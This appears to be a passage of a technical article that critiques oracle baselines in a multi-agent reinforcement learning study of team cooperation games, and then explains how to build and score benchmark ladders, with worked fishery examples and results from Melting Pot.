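(1/4) × 25 × 0.7 × (total effort)^−0.3 = 1,

which gives a total effort of about 137, or 34.2 per agent. Pant and Yu present the same expression as the effort of each agent, which would exceed the maximum of 50, and then give its value as 3.53. The table compares their figures with those in the documentation and with what the formula implies.

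| Effort of each agent | Share of maximum | Where the figure comes from | Team payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.53 | 7% | Equilibrium stated in the paper | 145 |
| 6.8 | 14% | Equilibrium stated in the documentation | 225 |
| 18.4 | 37% | Social optimum stated in the documentation | 433 |
| 34.2 | 68% | Equilibrium implied by the formula | 646 |
| 50 | 100% | Social optimum implied by the formula | 820 |

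Full effort is best for the team under this formula because another unit of effort would add about 3.6 to output and cost only 1, even when all four agents already contribute 50. The loyalty bonus further favors full effort, which remains best for any partner weights between 0 and 1.

The published formulas therefore can't explain the results in TeamProduction or LoyaltyTeam. If the formulas were correct, contributing 100 per cent in every round would be the best possible policy for the team, and no learner could beat the best of the 101 constants. A TeamProduction team contributing 40 per cent would get 457 per round, 44 per cent less than the best constant. Either the program uses different payoffs, the oracle doesn't represent the best constant, or both. The paper's separate description of TeamProduction gives another output rule, based on the geometric mean of the agents' efforts, with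 a bonus when total effort passes half the maximum.

This also makes it hard to judge how cooperative the learners were. Their effort of 35 to 45 per cent is several times the equilibrium stated in the paper, but well below the 68 per cent that the formula implies for purely selfish agents.

The documentation's optimum of 18.4 falls within ISAC's range, which may mean that ISAC was contributing a nearly constant amount. In that case, a modest error in the oracle could account for the surplus. Suppose output still grows as the 0.7 power of effort and cost is proportional to effort, but other constants put the optimum at 22.5, or 45 per cent of the maximum. A team that always contributed 22.5 would then earn about 1.3 per cent more than an oracle set at 18.4. This would match the margin reported for TeamProduction, even though no agent varied its effort.

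The 101 constants are spaced too finely to produce such a gap. With payoffs of this shape, rounding an optimum near 18.4 per cent to the nearest whole percentage would lower the payoff by less than 0.01 per cent. If the best of the 101 also earned about 1 per cent less than ISAC, ISAC's surplus would have to come from changes over time or differences between agents.

### Two different scores for the oracle

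An appendix to the paper gives average returns across the same five games, and its figure for the oracle doesn't match the main table.

| Source of the averages | Oracle_Loyalty | ISAC | ISAC's margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main table, averaged over the five games | 1,260,179 | 1,272,467 | +1.0% |
| Appendix | 1,295,480 | 1,272,300 | −1.8% |

The two figures for ISAC are almost identical, but the oracle's is 2.8 per cent higher in the appendix. If the appendix is right, ISAC earned less on average than the oracle, and the headline result is wrong for at least one game.

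ApacheProject accounts for 87 per cent of the oracle's total in the main table, so the error may lie entirely there. The oracle would then have earned about 5.66 million in ApacheProject, and ISAC would have earned 2.1 per cent less. The surpluses in the other four games could still be correct. The paper also gives this game five agents in the description of the study but six in the sections on failed training runs.

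Another possible cause is that the tables draw on different runs. MASAC's average is 1,138,192 in one table and 1,193,689 in the appendix, a difference of almost 5 per cent. But the oracle doesn't train, so the choice of training runs should affect its score much less than a learner's. Neither the paper nor the project's documentation reconciles the two oracle scores. The data file with the constant policies' results also lists every oracle's return in each game, so recomputing the averages could settle the conflict.

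### A schedule would be enough

Pant and Yu conclude from the surplus that learners can achieve more cooperation than stationary policies can. The experiment doesn't support this, because it compares ISAC only with policies that repeat one action. A feedback rule, such as "contribute more when the team's loyalty is low", is also stationary. A trained ISAC agent is stationary too, if the state includes everything the agent observes.

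According to the Coopetition-Gym documentation, each agent's observation contains everyone's latest actions, levels of trust and reputation, the weights, and the current round as a fraction of the episode. An agent can therefore learn to react to its partners, but it can also learn to ignore them and follow a schedule based on the current round.

Because of the loyalty bonus, varying effort over time can earn more than constant effort. Effort in an early round raises loyalty for the next ten rounds, while effort in the last round has no later benefit. With the published constants, full effort is best for the team even in the last round, but this changes if each unit of effort costs 5 instead of 1 in LoyaltyTeam. The best constant policy is then still full effort, which gives each agent a reward of 84.1 per round. The table shows what happens if all four agents reduce their effort from 50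 to 30 for the last five rounds.

| Round | Loyalty score | Reward of each agent | Gain over constant full effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| 96 | 1.00 | 96.1 | 12.0 |
| 97 | 0.96 | 93.4 | 9.3 |
| 98 | 0.92 | 90.6 | 6.6 |
| 99 | 0.88 | 87.9 | 3.9 |
| 100 | 0.84 | 85.2 | 1.2 |

The gain is about 33 per agent, or 0.4 per cent of the return over 100 rounds, not far below ISAC's surplus in this game. No agent reacts to another, and every agent gains from the reduction, whereas a last-round defection against tit-for-tat harms the other player.

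The paper's graph of ISAC overtaking the oracle is a stylised illustration of training and doesn't show how the agents' effort changes from round to round. Records of those changes would be informative, as would replaying the agents' actions with different partners or extending the games beyond their usual length.

### An audit with scripted actions

Pant and Yu write that an audit ruled out "temporal exploitation" as the source of the surplus, meaning gains that an agent makes at its partners' expense by timing its defections. The audit began with all agents contributing 50 per cent of their maximum. One agent then followed a script while the others continued as before:

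- defecting for the whole episode;
- defecting from a set point onwards, with nine such points between 50 and 99 per cent of the way through;
- defecting for the first 10 to 30 per cent of the episode;
- reducing effort gradually over the last 20 per cent;
- defecting only in the last round.

A script counted as exploitative if the agent that followed it gained and its partners lost. None of the 504 tests with a sudden switch to defection met this condition. Nine switch points, twenty games and three seeds would make 540 tests, so 36 are unaccounted for. Gradual reductions met it in six of the twenty games, with gains of 0.004 to 0.41 per cent of the baseline return. Pant and Yu suggest that small steps can stay below the threshold that triggers a game's sanctions.

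These gains are smaller than ISAC's surpluses, although the largest gain is about two thirds of the surplus in LoyaltyTeam. The paper doesn't name the six games, so some or all of them may be outside the collective-effort group. The audit also tried only one gradual pattern, whereas ISAC had a million training steps to find a better one.

More importantly, the audit measured what would happen if one agent followed a script, so it didn't test ISAC's policies. The same script produces the same result whichever algorithm is under study. Pant and Yu acknowledge this for a companion audit of fixed cooperation levels, in which every algorithm received identical results. They also list as a limitation that the audit doesn't cover learned strategies that depend on what a partner does.

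The definition of exploitation excludes the most likely kinds of schedule. In the LoyaltyTeam example, all the agents reduce their effort together and gain from it, so the audit wouldn't count this as exploitation even if it tried that pattern. The audit's result is evidence against one agent profiting from a sudden betrayal, but it doesn't show whether a team is reacting to events or following a shared timetable.

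The lack of gain from sudden defection may also mean that these situations offer little temptation to defect. In an ordinary public goods game, a player always gains by contributing nothing in the last round. But with the published payoffs for four agents, an agent that contributes 25 when the other three do the same gets 132 in that round, and would get only 128 by contributing nothing. The team's total effort of 100 is below the selfish equilibrium of 137, so a selfish agent would want to contribute more. The audit's starting point would then be a poor place to look for exploitation. Partner weights would reduce the temptation further, because a defector would bear part of the loss it caused.

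### When constant cooperation beat every learner

An earlier experiment by the same project had the opposite result. The documentation for Coopetition-Gym summarises tests of 20 algorithms in ten other games, five about interdependence and five about trust, covering 760 experiments and 76,000 evaluation episodes. A policy that always cooperated at 50 per cent did better than all the learning algorithms. The best of the 101 constants must do at least as well as that policy, so it would also have beaten the learners in those games.

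The project's explanation is that predictable cooperation builds trust. Pant and Yu's trust model makes this plausible. An agent's trust in its partner, *T*, lies between 0 and 1 and changes when the partner cooperates more or less than its usual level. If *s* is the strength of the surprise, between 0 and 1, then

a good surprise raises *T* by 0.10 × *s* × (1 − *T*), and

a bad surprise lowers *T* by 0.30 × *s* × *T*.

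At a trust level of 0.5, the strongest good surprise adds 0.05 and the strongest bad one subtracts 0.15. A partner that fluctuates evenly around its usual level therefore loses trust until *T* is close to 0.25, where gains and losses balance. A partner that always does the same thing causes no surprises and keeps its trust. Learners try different actions during training and may continue to vary them afterwards, which lowers trust under this rule.

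In the paper's definition, loyalty depends on average effort over the last few rounds, so the same fluctuations would leave it roughly unchanged. This may be one reason a learner did better in the collective-effort games. In the interdependence games, the relationship between the agents is fixed for the whole episode, so a learner gains nothing from changing its behaviour over time, and any error in its training makes it do worse than a well-chosen constant policy.

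The evidence for the trust explanation is limited. The project's claim that trust drives performance is based on a correlation of 0.552 between trust and return. A correlation of that size means trust accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in returns, but it doesn't show whether either causes the other. Cooperation could produce both high trust and high returns.

The result is also hard to check because the summary doesn't give the size of the margin or the returns in individual games. *Benchmark Results* (Pant and Yu, 2026), which should contain these details, states only that comprehensive benchmarks are forthcoming.

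The May 2026 paper compares learners in these ten games with equilibrium oracles, which are easier to beat, and doesn't repeat the earlier comparison. In the interdependence games, for example, one of the best algorithms averaged 69,613, while the equilibrium oracle averaged 19,095 over the four games in which it ran.

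## How to build an oracle baseline

An oracle baseline is a reference score computed with knowledge the learner lacks, such as the payoff rules or the co-players' strategies. Pant and Yu's comparison shows that a single score is hard to interpret. A learner may beat it by cooperating well, by timing its actions, or because the score is too low. An experimenter can tell these cases apart by computing several benchmarks, from the easiest to beat to the hardest.

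### Define the problem first

The learner and the benchmark have to play the same game for the same reward. Coopetition-Gym offers three rewards for every game, and the best fixed action under one may not be the best under another. The length of the game and what each policy can observe, including the round number, also have to match.

The experimenter then decides whose return counts. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) describes a suite of more than 50 multi-agent games in which trained agents meet unfamiliar co-players. Its main score is the average return of the trained agents alone. The total return of all players wouldn't work across the suite, because it is always zero in zero-sum games. Agapiou and colleagues suggest also measuring the co-players' average return, which shows whether the trained agents gained by lowering it.

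Finally, the experimenter specifies how the co-players behave. If they ignore the learner, one record of their moves is enough to evaluate any policy. If they react to its moves, as tit-for-tat does, each candidate policy needs its own game. If they learn, each candidate needs its own training run.

### A ladder of benchmarks

| Benchmark | How to find it | What a learner that beats it must have done |
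|---|---|---|
| Best shared constant | Grid search: run every level and keep the best | Varied its actions over time, or differed from the other players |
| Best constant for each player | Grid search over combinations of levels | Varied its actions over time |
| Best schedule | Trajectory optimisation: adjust the whole list of actions | Reacted to something |
| Best feedback rule | Dynamic programming, or a best response to frozen co-players | Used information or memory that the rule lacks |
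| Upper bound | Solve an easier version of the problem | Nothing: the calculation contains an error |

The last column holds only if each benchmark is the true best of its kind, which gets harder to ensure further down the table. With 101 levels of cooperation, finding the best shared constant takes 101 runs, while finding the best separate constants for four players takes about 104 million. Improving one player's level at a time needs fewer runs, but the search can stop at a combination that can be improved only by changing two players' levels at once.

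Trajectory optimisation starts from a list of actions, such as the best constant action repeated every round, and makes changes that raise the return. It can stop at a local optimum, so starting from several different lists helps. Dynamic programming works backwards from the last round and finds the exact optimum, but only if the game has few states. In larger games, the experimenter can freeze the co-players' policies and train a new agent against them. That agent's return is a lower bound on the best response's return, since a better policy may exist.

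Removing a constraint from the game, for example by letting one planner control every player and see everything, gives an upper bound on the return. The best return in this easier problem is at least as high as in the real one, so a policy that reaches the bound in the real game is optimal. If no policy found reaches it, the optimal return lies between the best return found and the bound.

Computing the best feedback rule both with and without a clock is also useful, because the difference between their payoffs is the value of knowing the time.

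### A three-round fishery

A small example shows how the benchmarks differ. A lake holds 10 fish. In each of three rounds, a boat catches some of them, and the remaining fish then double in number, up to a limit of 20. The goal is to maximize the total catch.

| Policy | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant catch | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 17.1 |
| Best "leave a set number" rule | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 |
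| Best schedule | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

If the boat catches *c* every round, 40 − 6*c* fish are available in round 3. The best constant catch takes all of them, so 40 − 6*c* = *c*, which gives *c* = 40/7 and a total of 17.1. A larger catch exhausts the stock too early.

The second policy leaves *L* fish in the lake each round and catches the rest. For *L* up to 10, the catches are 10 − *L*, *L* and *L*, a total of 10 + *L*. The best *L* is 10, because the total rises with *L* up to that point and the lake can't hold the offspring of more than 10 fish.

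Dynamic programming finds the best schedule. In round 3, the boat should catch everything. In round 2, each fish left behind becomes two, as long as no more than 10 are left, so the boat should leave 10 and catch any others. A stock of 20 at the start of round 2 then yields 10 + 20 = 30 fish. In round 1, the boat should leave all 10 fish to produce that stock, because leaving only 5 would reduce the total catch from 30 to 25.

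An upper bound confirms the result without any search. The lake starts with 10 fish and can gain at most 10 between rounds, which happens twice, so the boat can catch at most 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. This calculation relaxes the problem by ignoring whether the boat can fish as it likes and still get the full growth both times.

The schedule catches 75 per cent more than the best constant, although there is nobody to cooperate with. Of the 12.9 extra fish, 2.9 come from waiting for the stock to grow, and 10 come from emptying the lake in the last round. In a longer game, waiting accounts for most of the gain. Over 30 rounds, the best constant catches 150 fish, the rule that leaves 10 catches 290, and the best schedule catches 300. The longer game raises the rule's lead over the constant from 17 to 93 per cent and reduces the schedule's lead over the rule from 50 to 3 per cent.

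It would be wrong to conclude that a stationary policy can catch only 20 fish in the three-round game. The boat needs to do different things in rounds 2 and 3, and under the best schedule it sees a stock of 20 both times. But it can make the two rounds look different. Suppose it follows this rule:

- with a stock of 10, catch nothing;
- with a stock of 20, catch 10.01;
- with a stock of 19.98, catch everything.

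The boat catches 0, 10.01 and 19.98, a total of 29.99. The slightly larger catch in round 2 changes the stock just enough for the boat to recognize round 3. Making this change smaller brings the total arbitrarily close to 30, but a deterministic rule based on the stock alone can never reach 30. If the boat has to catch whole fish, the best such rule yields 29.

A neural network that observes the stock precisely could learn this trick, so a learner may be able to work out the round even when the round number is hidden. To test for this, an experimenter can round the observed stock or add a little noise to it, then check whether the learner's surplus remains.

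When fish breed unpredictably, a rule that reacts to the stock can beat any fixed schedule. Suppose that after each round the fish either double as before or fail to breed, with equal odds. The best schedule now averages 17.5, because it has to fix the second catch without knowing whether the stock is 10 or 20. A rule that sees both the stock and the round averages 20 by leaving 10 fish in each of the first two rounds and taking everything in the last. This 14 per cent gain comes from feedback about the fish alone.

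The choice of return matters once there is a second boat. In the original game, suppose a rival always takes 3 fish at the start of each round. The learner's best constant earns 8.1 in total. Its best response, again found by dynamic programming, is to catch 0, 1 and 17, which earns 18. The rival gets 9 in both cases. The learner more than doubles its return without harming the rival, but it isn't reacting to the rival, since the rival does the same thing whatever the learner does.

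### Rerunning co-players that learn

As with policy regret, co-players that learn have to be reset to their untrained state for each candidate policy. Substituting a candidate late in training gives the wrong answer because the co-players have already adapted to a different agent.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a constant defector earns 500 over 100 rounds against a frozen co-player that has learned to cooperate unconditionally with the trained agent. It earns only 100 against one that has learned to defect alongside the trained agent. Compared with these scores, the trained agent looks like a failure in the first case and a success in the second. The frozen test is useful, but as a measure of how exploitable the final policies are.

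Testing 101 constants with ten random seeds each takes 1,010 training runs, or about a billion steps at the million steps per run used in Pant and Yu's experiment. The experimenter can avoid most of these runs by first testing every constant with one or two seeds, dropping those that are clearly poor, and running the remaining seeds only for the rest.

### The cost of finding the best strategy

Constant policies are easy to list, but there are about 10³⁰ possible schedules for 100 rounds with two actions, too many to try. Dynamic programming often fails too, because the state has to include everything the co-player remembers. For a learner such as multiplicative weights, the state includes a running total for each of its actions, and the number of possible combinations of totals can be enormous.

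Three theorems show that better methods alone would not remove this difficulty. All three assume that P ≠ NP, which means that some problems whose solutions can be checked quickly can't be solved quickly. They also assume that the optimiser knows the payoffs and exactly how the learner works.

In 2024, Assos and colleagues studied a learner that always plays the action with the best record so far. They built games in which the optimiser can earn a point in every one of *T* rounds only if a network has a route that visits each node once and returns to the start. Otherwise, it can earn at most *T* − 1. Finding such routes is a hard problem, so finding the optimiser's best schedule is hard too. But the two cases differ by only one point, so the theorem left open whether an optimiser could quickly find a schedule nearly as good as the best one.

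Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman (2025) closed most of that gap in *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners*. They proved that no fast method can always come within a certain fixed amount per round of the best schedule's payoff against multiplicative weights, so the total shortfall can grow in proportion to the length of the game. This holds even when the learner changes its behaviour very slowly.

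*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extends this result to all mean-based learners that follow the best-performing actions closely enough. Letting the optimiser randomise in every round, while still comparing it with the best schedule of definite actions, doesn't make the problem easy.

Their proof turns a network into a game. For each node, the optimiser has an action that "activates" it and one that "harvests" it, and the learner has a matching action. The optimiser earns a point only when it harvests a node while the learner plays the matching action. Play can go as follows, where *k* is a large number:

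1. The optimiser plays a setup action until the learner's total for every matching action has fallen to −*k*.
2. It activates one node for 1.5*k* rounds, which raises the total for that node's action to *k*/2 and makes it the learner's favourite.
3. It harvests the node for *k*/2 rounds and earns about a point in each, while the total falls back to zero.
4. It moves on to another node.

The learner also has an "alarm" action for every link in the network. If the optimiser activates both ends of a link, the total for that link's alarm rises above the total for either matching action, and the learner plays the alarm instead. To earn a lot, the optimiser therefore needs a large set of nodes with no links between them. Even approximating the largest such set is hard, so finding a near-optimal strategy is hard too.

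These theorems concern worst-case games, which are built for the proof and have a number of actions that grows with the number of rounds. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis leave open whether small random changes to the payoffs would make the problem tractable. The theorems also don't imply that a typical social dilemma is hard. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, constant defection is nearly optimal against a learner with no external regret.

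Several other cases are also manageable:

- **The learner has stopped learning.** If it plays the same odds in every round, the best reply is a fixed action.
- **The learner has a short memory.** Assos and colleagues cite an efficient method by Masoumian and Wright for learners of this kind.
- **The learner has no swap regret.** The benchmark is then the Stackelberg value. To compute it, the optimiser takes each of the learner's actions in turn, finds the most profitable mix to which that action is a best reply, and keeps the best result. Each step is a linear programme, a standard problem that computers solve quickly.
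- **The players' payoffs sum to zero.** Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis prove that the optimiser can simply play its best reply to the learner's current odds in each round. Its total then falls short of the best possible by no more than the limit on the learner's regret.

Assos and colleagues proved in 2024 that in zero-sum games, one constant mix of actions is the best strategy against a continuously updating version of multiplicative weights, so no schedule can improve on it. The proof doesn't cover social dilemmas, because they aren't zero-sum.

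Knowing more about the learner may help in the remaining cases. *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (2026) proposes giving the optimiser advice about the learner's algorithm. The optimiser then computes its strategy using the algorithm described by the advice as a stand-in for the learner.

In most experiments with learning co-players, the lower rungs of the ladder will therefore be estimates. An experimenter should report the result as "the best schedule found", along with how long the search took and an upper bound. If a learner beats that schedule, the search may have missed a better one, so the surplus doesn't yet prove that the learner reacted to anything.

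### Choosing and scoring on separate seeds

Picking the highest score from a long list introduces an upward bias, because the highest score is likely to have benefited from random error. If 101 constants are equally good and each measured score has an independent random error with standard deviation *s*, the highest score will on average be about 2.5*s* above the true value.

For example, suppose every constant has a true return of 100 and individual runs vary with a standard deviation of 5. An average over ten seeds then has a standard error *s* of about 1.6, and the best constant will appear to earn about 104. A learner that truly earns 101, which is 1 per cent more than any constant, will appear to do about 3 per cent worse than the best one. The bias is smaller if only a few constants are close to the best, or if random events affect all of them alike.

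The learner's score can be biased in the same way. If an experimenter trains sixteen equally good algorithms and reports only the highest score, that score will be about 1.8*s* too high. The two biases have opposite effects on the comparison, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

The remedy is to use one set of seeds to pick the best constant and the best algorithm, then run both again with new seeds and report only the new scores. The new score of the chosen constant is unbiased. It may still be slightly below that of the true best constant if the first set was too small to identify it, so it is worth running close contenders more times.

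Pairing makes the comparison more precise. The experimenter runs the learner and the benchmark with the same seeds, so both face the same starting conditions and random events, and then analyses the difference for each seed. If both scores have a standard deviation of 5 and their correlation is 0.9, ten seeds give the following 95 per cent intervals for the difference.

| Comparison | 95% interval |
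|---|---|
| Separate seeds | ± 4.7 |
| Paired seeds | ± 1.6 |

Even the paired interval is too wide to detect a difference of 1. Narrowing it to ± 0.5 would take nearly 80 seeds with pairing and nearly 800 without. Pairing helps less when the correlation between paired results is low, which may happen if training amplifies small differences between runs.

The number of training runs matters more than the number of test games. Playing one trained agent 1,000 times measures that agent's return very accurately but gives little information about the return of an agent from another training run. In the baseline experiments for Melting Pot 2.0, Agapiou and colleagues trained each type of agent three times per game. According to *Beyond the high score* (2025), a later competition based on Melting Pot tested entries on 51 unseen scenarios, with 80 episodes for most entries and 20 for the lower-scoring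 ones. Running a quarter as many episodes doubles the random error in an entry's average.

### Scaling the gap

Percentage improvement is a poor measure when the benchmark is close to zero. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma where mutual defection pays 0 and mutual cooperation pays 1, the best constant policy earns 0.02 per round and the learner earns 0.12, which is 500 per cent more. Adding 2 to every payoff doesn't change the players' incentives, but the scores become 2.02 and 2.12 and the advantage falls to about 5 per cent. If the constant policy had earned −0.02 instead, the original advantage would be calculated as −700 per cent, even though the learner did better.

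The difference in return per round, here 0.1, doesn't have this problem. To compare games with different units, an experimenter can place each score on a scale between two reference points:

scaled score = (learner − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

Adding a constant to every payoff or multiplying them all by the same positive number leaves this score unchanged. The main issue is then how to choose the floor and ceiling.

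In Melting Pot, Agapiou and colleagues roughly estimate the lower limit on scores with an agent that acts at random, and the upper limit with an "exploiter", an agent that trains for a billion steps directly on the test scenario. The exploiter is trained as a best response to the scenario's frozen co-players, which ordinary agents never meet in training.

*Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (2021) reports results from the first version of the suite, which show that a floor is useful and that this ceiling is weak. The table compares V-MPO, a general-purpose learning algorithm, with the two reference agents.

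| Scenario | Random agent | Exploiter | V-MPO | V-MPO's scaled score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collaborative Cooking: Passable, scenario 1 | 108.8 | 118.3 | 67.3 | −4.4 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed, scenario 0 | 0.2 | 36.1 | 96.8 | 2.7 |
| Commons Harvest: Closed, scenario 2 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 81.2 | Undefined |

In the cooking scenario, an agent that acts at random gets 92 per cent of the exploiter's return, presumably because its co-players do most of the cooking, so a plain percentage would make it look excellent. In Commons Harvest, where agents must leave some apples so that more can regrow, V-MPO earned far more than the exploiter. In one scenario the exploiter earned nothing, so the scale had a range of zero.

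An exploiter can fail because it has to learn restraint from scratch, and more direct training on the test doesn't guarantee that it will. Its score is therefore only a lower bound on the best response's score. In Commons Harvest, for example, Advantage Alignment scored 1.63 on this kind of scale. A score above 1 shows that the exploiter wasn't the best possible policy, but not how far the new agent was from the best. Adding simple hand-written rules to the reference pool, such as "never take the last apple in a patch", would be an easy way to raise a reference score that is too low.

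### A learner at 99 per cent of a formula

An experimenter can also compute the ceiling from the payoffs. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (Lin, Poupart and colleagues, 2026) does this for a game about reputation. In each interaction, a donor chooses how much to give, from 0 to 1. A full donation costs the donor 1 and gives the recipient 10. The recipient then rates the donor, and later partners can see the rating.

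In the main test, one learner played with two co-players that had fixed policies: a defector that never gave, and a cooperator that gave more when its own reputation and its recipient's were both high. The learner therefore had to protect its own reputation without wasting donations on the defector, and to rate others in a way that kept the cooperator generous. To do this, it fitted models of its co-players to their public behaviour and calculated how each of its choices would affect their later donations.

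The reference score was 2.25 per interaction. The learner is the donor in half of its interactions and the recipient in the other half, so it averages (10 − 1)/2 = 4.5 with the cooperator if both always give in full. With the defector it averages 0 if neither gives, so its overall average is 2.25.

The learner averaged 2.225 over 20 training runs, which is 99 per cent of the reference. Lin and colleagues report a standard deviation of 0.028 between runs, which implies a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2.21 to 2.24 for the average. Three standard algorithms that learn without modelling their co-players averaged between 1.54 and 1.81, and all three ended up giving the same amount to everyone.

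However, the reference describes full cooperation and isn't a proven maximum. A simple upper bound is 2.5, which the learner would get if the cooperator always gave in full and the learner never gave anything. The learner reached 2.225, or 89 per cent of that bound, so the true maximum lies between the two. Because the co-players are frozen, an experimenter could narrow the range with dynamic programming over a grid of reputations.

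The learner also beat the reference in another test, averaging 2.34, or 104 per cent of the reference, with a different cooperator whose generosity depended only on its own reputation. Lin and colleagues describe the learner's policy as constant cooperation, but a learner that always gave the maximum could earn at most 2.0, because donating to the defector would also reduce its score. To reach 2.34, it must have given about a third of the maximum or less.

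The formula also stays the same when the game changes. When each pair could meet only once per episode in each role, the learner's score in the main test fell to 79 per cent of the reference. The learner may have learned less well, or the new conditions may have prevented any policy from scoring much higher. Only a benchmark computed for those conditions could distinguish these explanations.

The study also shows that a benchmark computed inside a learned model can be too high. In a related test where the learner controlled only its donations, its payoff in the fitted model was about 1.0 higher than in the real game, where successful runs averaged 3.06. The model's individual predictions were accurate, but small errors accumulated over about 50 interactions. A planner can use a model to search for a good policy, but the policy should be scored in the real game.

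The study did not include a grid search over constant policies. The three standard algorithms settled on constant policies, but not necessarily the best ones. The learner's 23 per cent lead over the highest-scoring of them may therefore overstate the value of reacting to reputations. With 101 levels of giving and 101 possible ratings, there are 10,201 constant policies to test. The co-players don't learn, so each test needs only a batch of games and no retraining.
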